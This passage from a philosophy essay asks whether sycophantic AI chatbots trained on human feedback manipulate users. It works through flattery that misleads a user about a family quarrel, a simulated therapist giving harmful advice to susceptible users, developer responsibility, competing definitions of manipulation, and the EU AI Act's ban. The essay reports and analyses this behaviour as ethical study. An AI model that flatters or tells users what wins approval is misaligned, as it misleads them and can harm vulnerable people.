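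Counting the training as the source because it explains the general pattern would also make some good teaching count as manipulation. Suppose developers use pupils' feedback to train a mathematics tutor that explains fractions very clearly. Its training would be a stable predictor of pupils' correct answers, whatever their age and whatever they found confusing at first, so by the same reasoning the tutor would be manipulating them.

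We could also divide the role of source between Amir and the training. Tierney and Glick mention that such shares could add up to one, so that a larger share for one party would leave less for the other. They object that this conflicts with much philosophical work on responsibility, including Zimmerman's argument that several people can each be fully responsible for what they do as a group. Their objection seems right here too, because the developers' responsibility for bad advice doesn't have to reduce Amir's responsibility for how he treats his sister.

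The agreeable chatbot falls somewhere between Diana, who designed Ernie to perform a particular act, and the storm that changed kind Natalie's values. As with the storm, nobody wanted the act that resulted. But such storms would probably affect people in many different ways, while the chatbot keeps having the same kind of effect because people approved of similar answers in the past.

This regularity also makes sycophancy foreseeable, unlike the outcome in most accidental-result cases. A company that has read the research on sycophancy can foresee that its chatbot will tell some people they are right when they are wrong, whereas the psychologists who made Sally a killer could not have foreseen that a second neighbour would walk past her window at the wrong moment.

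### Missed cases and false alarms

The table shows which criteria count the chatbot's influence as manipulation. The last two rows describe harmless influences that a criterion would count as manipulation only if we broadened it to cover sycophancy.

| Influence | Means | Counterfactual control | External cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreeable chatbot tells Amir he is right | No | No | No |
| The therapist encourages a susceptible user's harmful habit | Only if the chatbot has an end | No | No |
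| The booking assistant talks users out of travelling | Only if the chatbot has an end | Yes, if the training target replaces the aim | No |
| An honest chatbot gives such good answers that people return | No | Yes, if returning is the act | No |
| A tutor explains fractions clearly | No | No, if only its aim varies and it stays honest | Yes, if the pattern across pupils decides |

The AI therapist is the clearest case that the criteria miss. It responds to signs that a person is susceptible by giving them harmful advice, and most people would call a human therapist who did this manipulative. Two of the criteria don't count this as manipulation, and the means criterion does only if "end" is defined broadly. The external-cause criterion also misses the booking assistant, because a user who drops a trip has still made that decision.

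The agreeable chatbot is less clearly a missed case. Some users describe flattery from chatbots as manipulation, but others would say that Amir merely got bad advice. If they are right, all three criteria classify his case correctly.

Broadening a criterion to cover sycophancy, such as by treating approval as the controlled act, would also make it wrongly classify the honest chatbot and the tutor as manipulative, because the broader criterion doesn't distinguish good ways of pleasing or changing people from bad ones.

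The criteria also succeed in some cases involving training on human feedback. None of the three counts a chatbot as manipulative for agreeing with a user who is right, at least when the criteria aren't stretched. The means criterion explains what is wrong when a company deliberately asks for flattery, and the control criterion can apply to a system that steers everyone towards the same outcome, even if nobody chose it.

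### Whether the developer is the manipulator

If a chatbot has no intentions, perhaps the company behind it is the manipulator. Users disagreed about this in the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied. Many explained sycophancy as a by-product of training. Many others thought OpenAI had deliberately made its chatbot agreeable to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability, and some blamed users themselves.

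Graff examines a similar question about social media. In his example, an algorithm has learned that people like Alice tend to click on concert advertisements after seeing photographs of friends at parties. Alice feels her life is dull and buys two tickets. Graff considers three possible holders of a manipulative intention and finds a problem with each.

The company itself might have the intention, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions apart from those of the people in them. We might attribute an intention to a company if it helps explain the company's decisions and statements. But companies control their statements carefully, and these are often too general to show what they intend. Nys and Engelen take Google's advice to app makers on maximising revenue as evidence of a manipulative intention. Graff replies that Google didn't say what kinds of influence the apps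 should use.

Individual employees might have the intention instead, but a harm can be foreseeable to the organisation as a whole without being foreseeable to anyone in it. One team might choose the rating button, another train the reward model and a third run the tests, with nobody able to see the combined effect. Attributing the intention to the algorithm brings back the dispute about whether machines have intentions.

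These difficulties matter less on Baron's account, which requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A company that trains on users' ratings usually wants people to keep using its product. Whether it is reckless depends partly on what it knows. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update, but a developer that trained on users' ratings without such a test today would have much less excuse.

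A company can also select for flattery without asking for it. Carroll and colleagues point out that when engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust a recommendation system, the process can favour manipulative strategies that increase profits, even if each version is trained only for short-term results. A chatbot company could produce the same effect by trying several versions and keeping the one that retained the most users. Its managers would then be using people's weakness for flattery to increase revenue, even if they never discussed it.

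Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the survey found no clear trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. This evidence is indirect, but companies don't appear to be competing to flatter users. The results could reflect a shared by-product of training, or a deliberate choice by companies to provide about as much validation as users like.

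A company that deliberately chose flattery would be manipulating Amir into liking and using the chatbot. The means criterion would apply because the plan depends on his taking empty praise seriously. However, the company would not be aiming to stop him apologising, and the damage to his relationship with his sister would be a side effect. Blaming the developer therefore identifies a manipulator in some cases, but it doesn't mean that the developer controlled Amir's refusal to apologise.

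A developer might also argue that every way of training a chatbot influences people, so it can't be blamed for choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with an example about a crowded train. Jones cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival job candidate out of the door. The comparison is a good reply to a company that chooses flattery for profit, but a weaker one to a company that tried to train an honest chatbot and partly failed.

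De Marco and Cyr's variation on the case of Mac and Claudia helps test how much a company's own role in making a model flattering should matter. Before Mac can use his machine on Claudia, a stranger named Tom, using an identical machine, accidentally turns her into a killer. Mac discovers this and waits without intervening. Similarly, a company might plan to make its chatbot more flattering, then find that training data from another laboratory has already done so. If it releases the model unchanged because flattery is profitable, it has done more than Mac, since the release exposes people to the flattery. On the means criterion, a company that releases the same model without noticing the problem has not manipulated anyone, although its users receive identical answers.

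### Whether sycophancy is a different wrong

Defenders of the criteria could accept all these verdicts and argue that sycophancy is wrong for another reason. A doctor who hates awkward conversations might tell patients not to worry about their drinking. The doctor is failing them badly, but it would be odd to call this manipulating them into drinking.

Graff takes a similar approach to social media. He argues that exposing people to a predictable and avoidable risk to their autonomy can be wrong, as a form of negligence. He leaves open whether to call the influence manipulation. The charge of negligence could also apply to a company that knows its chatbot validates people who are in the wrong and does nothing about it, whatever its intentions.

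Patricia Greenspan's account of why manipulation is wrong, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests another explanation. She holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which vary from one relationship to another. We can apply this idea to sycophancy without deciding whether sycophancy is manipulation. If Amir asks for an honest opinion, a flattering answer breaks the terms on which he asked. If he only wants comfort after a terrible day, the same answer might be acceptable. It is difficult to tell which terms apply to a chatbot because people use chatbots as both advisers and companions, sometimes in the same conversation.

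This defence is fairly convincing for the agreeable chatbot, because it explains what is wrong with the advice without inventing a plan or an act that the chatbot controls. If it is right, a rule that prohibited only manipulation would not cover advice like Amir's, and regulators would need a separate duty of honesty or care.

The defence is weaker for the simulated therapist, which gives good advice to most people and harmful advice to the few who will reward it, whereas the doctor who avoids awkward conversations gives every patient the same false reassurance. The company that trained the chatbot may have been negligent, but negligence doesn't describe how the chatbot treats those few. It gives them harmful advice because such advice worked on people like them, which differs from ordinary manipulation only in that nobody planned it.

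## Definitions that do not need a controlling manipulator

A definition of manipulation that covers the simulated therapist cannot require a plan or control over one particular act. Philosophers have proposed several definitions that might qualify, based on how an influence works or what it does to the target. A good definition must also exclude rational persuasion, so it should distinguish the flattery that misled Amir about his sister from an accurate argument that changes someone's mind.

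### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying that it influences people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. Graff adds that, on their account, the influencer must hide the influence intentionally, which would exclude sycophancy that nobody designed.

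Without that requirement, the definition covers a user who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion, but not one who recognises the flattery. Eugene Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him. Under this definition, it would have stopped manipulating him as soon as he saw through the flattery, although his delusion continued to grow. The words "couldn't easily" are also a problem. Some Reddit users exposed their chatbot's sycophancy by asking the same question from the opposite side. If that counts as an easy way to find out, the definition implies that the chatbot doesn't manipulate even the people who never try it.

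Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks what must stay hidden for influence to count as manipulation. It could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the influence. If it is the last, all unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. The choice also affects whether factual persuasion counts as manipulation. A chatbot that openly argues against universal basic income hides very little, but one that makes the same accurate points under secret instructions while appearing neutral hides its operator's aim. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. By that criterion, the second chatbot could be manipulative even if its argument is sound.

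The main objection is that people often manipulate others openly, for example by nagging or guilt-tripping them. Klenk gives two more examples. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies, and the buyers know why. A website makes cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up, though they can see what it is doing. Conversely, people make many decisions using mental shortcuts they don't notice, and triggering one isn't always manipulative.

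Klenk also has a moral objection. If manipulation ends once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to train victims to notice it, when regulators should be dealing with the people responsible. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as common in manipulation but neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This seems right, because concealment often explains why flattery works, but recognising flattery doesn't always stop it from working.

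### Inducing mistakes

In his 2025 book, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or excessive guilt, or an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's better judgement. The definition thus covers both trickery and pressure, whether or not the target notices.

Amir's case fits this definition well if he owed his sister an apology, because the chatbot's answer works by making him believe that he didn't. An accurate and fairly presented argument causes no mistake, so it isn't manipulation. It is less clear whether a model manipulates people when it persuades them with a mixture of true and false claims, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the false claims contributed little to the persuasion, the conversations caused mistakes but didn't persuade people by means of them.

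A weather forecaster who honestly but wrongly predicts sunshine also induces a mistake when people leave their umbrellas at home. An earlier version of the theory, in Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, avoids this problem by describing manipulation as the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. This excludes the forecaster, who isn't trying to cause a mistake, but it also excludes a chatbot that has no aims. A defender of the theory therefore has to choose between counting honest errors as manipulation and excluding most sycophancy.

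The theory also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own standards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects with the case of a racist school principal who talks down to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid and unable to think clearly. He sincerely believes this is how she should be, so by his own standards he isn't leading her astray. Werner then imagines Egon, who thinks the ideal state for other people is whatever suits Egon. By Noggle's standard, Egon could never manipulate anyone, however he treated them.

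A chatbot trained on approval might resemble Egon. Its standard for what users should believe, if it has one, could be whatever pleases them. Flattering Amir would then bring him closer to the chatbot's ideal. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, which avoids this result but requires us to decide who was right in a family quarrel. That may be possible when someone has faked a signature, but it is much harder when two siblings remember a conversation differently.

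Cohen has two doubts about the 2025 version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is whether pressure always works through akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement. A teenager who smokes because of peer pressure may sensibly judge that keeping his friends matters more to him than avoiding one cigarette, so he gives in to manipulation without akrasia. The second doubt is about why manipulation is bad. People often experience it as a violation, but a mistake such as adding up a bill wrongly isn't one. This objection seems serious in Othello's case but less so in Amir's, since Amir might feel only that he had received poor advice.

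### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines an influence as manipulative if it aims at a goal and the purpose of revealing reasons to the target doesn't explain the choice of means. Manipulators can plan carefully, as Iago does, and still not care whether their method shows the target a reason. Klenk used to call this "carelessness" but changed the word to "indifference" because the earlier term made people think manipulators were lazy.

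The goal can be a function rather than anyone's intention, where a function is an effect that explains why something is the way it is. A cancellation page has the function of keeping subscribers if that effect explains why the page is so awkward, even if nobody set out to trap them. Klenk gives the example of software that tests versions of a website and automatically installs whichever sells most. The owner may end up with a deceptive page without intending to trick anyone. This can count as manipulation on the indifference view, but not on an account that requires an attempt to cause mistakes.

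Training on human feedback works similarly. If the model tells Amir that he set a healthy boundary, and does so because answers like this won raters' approval, its answer is manipulative. The therapist's harmful advice is a clearer case. Klenk described chatbots tuned for effective influence as a future possibility, but Meta has since developed its AI characters to increase engagement.

But approval also explains good answers. A chatbot may explain fractions clearly because raters liked clear explanations. Klenk acknowledges that the view risks making all generative AI manipulative, which would leave us unable to distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. One could reply by asking why the raters approved. If they liked the explanation of fractions because it helped them see why the answer was right, then the fact that it reveals reasons partly explains why the chatbot gives it. This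 would separate good answers from manipulative ones, but the definition would then depend on the raters' reasons, and preference data record only which answer a rater chose.

Klenk suggests a more practical test, which compares what the system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A large gap is a sign of indifference. An adviser who wanted Amir to see the relevant reasons would at least have mentioned his sister's side. The test is similar to Li and colleagues' comparison with an honest adviser.

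However, the test and the definition can give different results. Moti Gorin imagines a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks this is the best way to win. Klenk believes she still acts manipulatively, since she would change her methods if voters were less rational. But a politician who cared about showing voters the truth could have given the same speech, so the comparison would reveal no difference.

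Factual persuasion by AI raises the same problem. Suppose a campaign tells a model to concentrate on facts and evidence only because this makes it more persuasive, and every claim the model makes is true and fairly presented. On Klenk's view, the campaign manipulates its audience. A charity that gave the same instruction to help people understand the issue would not be manipulating its audience, even if the text were identical. The campaign deserves criticism if it would have lied just as readily. But its readers received good reasons and responded to them, so it is odd to say that it manipulated them.

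The definition also seems to cover harmless influences such as dressing well for an interview, since applicants don't choose their clothes to reveal a reason for hiring them.

### Choices under better conditions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) calls a statement manipulative if it leads people away from what they would choose under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from what they would believe under those conditions. Neither definition requires intent. Tarsney also argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people, which makes it easier to accept a definition that covers some innocent errors.

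The chatbot's answer to Amir was manipulative if he would apologise given more knowledge of his sister's side and time to think. If he would still refuse, it wasn't manipulative, even if the chatbot would have said the same thing to anybody. Because the definition applies to each person separately, it still works when a chatbot's effects on people with opposite leanings cancel out.

Unlike counterfactual control, it also distinguishes talking people into a false conspiracy theory from talking them out of it. A person with good information would presumably reject the theory, so a correction based on accurate evidence moves people towards what they would believe if they were well informed, while a fabricated argument for the theory moves them away from it.

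What this definition counts as manipulation depends on what the semi-ideal conditions are. If they include every relevant fact and unlimited time, almost any short answer could lead someone away from the choice they would make under those conditions. If they include only the facts the chatbot mentioned, a selective adviser will easily pass as non-manipulative. A sensible standard would be somewhere in between, such as the main evidence on each side and an afternoon to consider it. But someone would have to decide what the main evidence was, and people who disagree about vaccines or basic income often disagree about that too. Steven Byrnes's doubt that unlimited reflection has a definite result also applies to limited reflection if the order in which people hear the evidence affects what they conclude.

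Applying Tarsney's definition to one statement at a time also causes a problem. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, even an impartial chatbot sometimes reports a true fact that makes vaccines look dangerous. The user would believe that vaccines are safe if she had all the facts, so the statement leads her away from what she would believe under better conditions and could count as deceptive. The sycophantic chatbot might report the same fact. The two chatbots differ in how they choose facts over many rounds, so the definition would work better if it applied to a chatbot's whole way of answering.

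### Starting with the person affected

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk defines manipulation from the target's side. He holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. For example, Iago violates Othello's entitlement to the truth, and this injustice explains why Othello believes Desdemona has betrayed him and why he kills her.

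Klenk supports the account with variations on Othello's story. If Iago were a cyborg, Othello would have the same complaint, so it doesn't matter what kind of thing misled him. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, his belief would be true but still manipulated, because of how he came to hold it. If he had formed the belief after a bad dream, it would be tragic but not manipulated, since no injustice would explain it. The account also gives the right verdict about kind Natalie, whose values changed in a storm.

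Klenk's account has an advantage over Noggle's and Tarsney's definitions in the true-belief case. If a chatbot invents evidence to talk someone out of a false conspiracy theory, the person ends up with the belief they would have had under better conditions, but they can still complain that it lied to them. On Klenk's account, that lie can be enough to make the new belief manipulated, whereas honest factual persuasion denies people nothing they are owed.

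Whether Amir was manipulated depends on whether he was entitled to a more honest answer. He probably was entitled to one if he asked for an impartial opinion and the company advertised its chatbot as a reliable adviser. His entitlement is less obvious if he was using an app advertised only as a sympathetic friend. The account therefore needs a theory of what chatbots, or the companies that provide them, owe their users.

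Critics may object that some manipulated behaviour involves no injustice, such as responding to a partner's sulking or to flirtation. Klenk replies that the injustice can be trivial and that such behaviour can be acceptable overall. This reply saves the definition, but if we look for a tiny injustice whenever we already believe that someone was manipulated, the injustice no longer helps us decide whether they were. Gibert's appeal to infringed rights has a similar difficulty.

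Graff objects to predictable, avoidable risks to autonomy whether or not the influence is manipulation. On Graff's account, autonomy requires that people can act for genuine reasons and that those reasons fit their wider commitments and plans. The right to one's own reasons in the title of Graff's article covers both requirements.

In Graff's example, Alice buys concert tickets. Going to the concert may be a perfectly good idea, but her reason for buying the tickets may have little to do with how she wants to live. In a variation, her friend Brandon invites her to the concert while she is feeling dissatisfied with her life. Her decision may be just as poor, but there is nothing wrong with his invitation because he doesn't know how she feels.

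Flattery clearly threatens the first part of autonomy, because it leads Amir to overlook a reason to apologise. The second part is harder to apply to flattery, because a sycophantic chatbot often strengthens a user's existing commitments, and the user may then act on reasons that fit those commitments too closely. Accurate persuasion usually helps people act for genuine reasons, but a model that makes many claims quickly gives them little chance to work out how the claims bear on their lives.

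The developer's position is also easier to judge on this view than on one that requires intention, because developers now know that training can produce sycophancy. But they can't prevent all of it, and refusing to release any chatbot would be a drastic way to avoid the risk, so we would need to know how much risk is acceptable and what precautions are reasonable. Graff acknowledges such limits and doubts that philosophers can draw a sharp line between harmful and harmless online influence. The proposal is meant to identify warning signs that call for further investigation.

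### A concept without a definition

The definitions disagree even about simple cases. The table applies them to an accurate argument and to flattery that misleads someone about a decision.

| Definition | Flattery the user doesn't notice | Flattery the user recognises but still acts on | An accurate, fair argument used only because it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if nobody has to hide it intentionally | No | No, unless a hidden aim is enough |
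| Inducing a mistake | Yes, if no attempt is necessary | Yes, if no attempt is necessary | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if approval explains the answer | Yes, if approval explains the answer | Yes |
| Semi-ideal conditions | Yes, if the user would then choose differently | Yes, if the user would then choose differently | No |
| Injustice | Yes, if the user was owed honesty | Yes, if the user was owed honesty | Probably not |

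Cohen would not be surprised. He argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation, because it is a cluster concept, whose instances resemble clear examples to a greater or lesser degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. How well this metaphor fits depends on several features:

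- the influencer intends to work on the target in this mechanical way
- the influence operates by "getting into the target's head"
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities
- it isn't transparent
- it has effects the target doesn't want
- it differs from what people would expect in the situation

Amir's chatbot exploits his wish to be in the right without telling him. It probably lacks the intention, and the flattery may even be expected, since many people now know that chatbots flatter, so his case is somewhere in the middle. The therapist is closer to the clear examples because it responds to signs of a particular person's weakness and gives advice that nobody expects from a therapist. An accurate argument has hardly any of the features, even if the person making it cares only about winning.

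These verdicts are more believable than those of any single definition. But two people could agree about every feature of Amir's case and still disagree about whether to call it manipulation, and Cohen's theory gives them no way to settle it. He thinks the concept itself has no sharp boundary. Felicia Ackerman reached a similar conclusion in 1995, when she described manipulation as having "combinatorial vagueness".

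Anne Barnhill suggests that we can proceed without a boundary by finding the feature of an influence that makes people complain of manipulation, and asking whether that feature is objectionable. We could then criticise Amir's chatbot for ignoring his sister's point of view, whether or not we call that manipulation. Legislators have less freedom, because they have to define what they ban. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for them if it picks out the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate.

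### The European Union's ban

The European Union adopted such a definition in 2024. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that meet all of these conditions:

1. Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Objective or effect: the technique is meant to distort people's behaviour materially, or does so in practice, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
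3. Decision: it thereby causes them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. Harm: this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The article combines elements of several of the theories. Subliminal techniques are hidden influences, and a loss of the ability to make an informed decision resembles Graff's loss of autonomy. The condition about decisions compares what people do with what they would have done without the technique, much as Dahl's measure of power does. The law does not require that the system could have steered people towards a different act.

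The Act's wording is ambiguous about intent. "Purposefully" suggests that someone must have chosen the technique, while "or the effect" suggests that results can be enough. According to the preamble, a provider or deployer need not intend to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, repeat this and allow the ban to cover a system that has learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it. This resembles Klenk's idea that a technique can have a function nobody chose. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

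Amir's chatbot would probably be legal. Even if its flattery counted as a manipulative technique and changed his decision, a longer quarrel with his sister is unlikely to be significant harm. It would also be hard to prove what he would have done without the chatbot.

A real product that behaved like the simulated therapist would be much easier to bring under the ban, because it would encourage vulnerable users to follow harmful impulses and the damage could be severe. The remaining dispute would be whether its technique was purposeful, since a company could point out that nobody asked for this behaviour. The guidelines and the preamble both weaken that defence. The preamble treats distortion differently when it comes from unforeseeable factors outside the system, but sycophancy comes from the system's own training, and developers have known about it for years.

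Cases like Torres's are harder, because the harm may build up over hundreds of messages that seem innocent on their own. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but argues that it is unlikely to prevent harm from long, manipulative conversations with chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce someone's distress for months without saying anything that looks like a manipulative technique. Krook is particularly worried about therapeutic chatbots with human names and faces, since people trust them more.

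Krook also does not think it is enough to tell users that they are talking to an AI. People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is, and there is some evidence that telling them increases their trust in it.

Political persuasion fits the article poorly for a different reason. The ban also requires significant harm. A campaign chatbot that invents evidence may well be using a deceptive technique, and it may change how people vote, but it isn't clear that choosing a different candidate significantly harms the voter, even if the choice is based on a lie.
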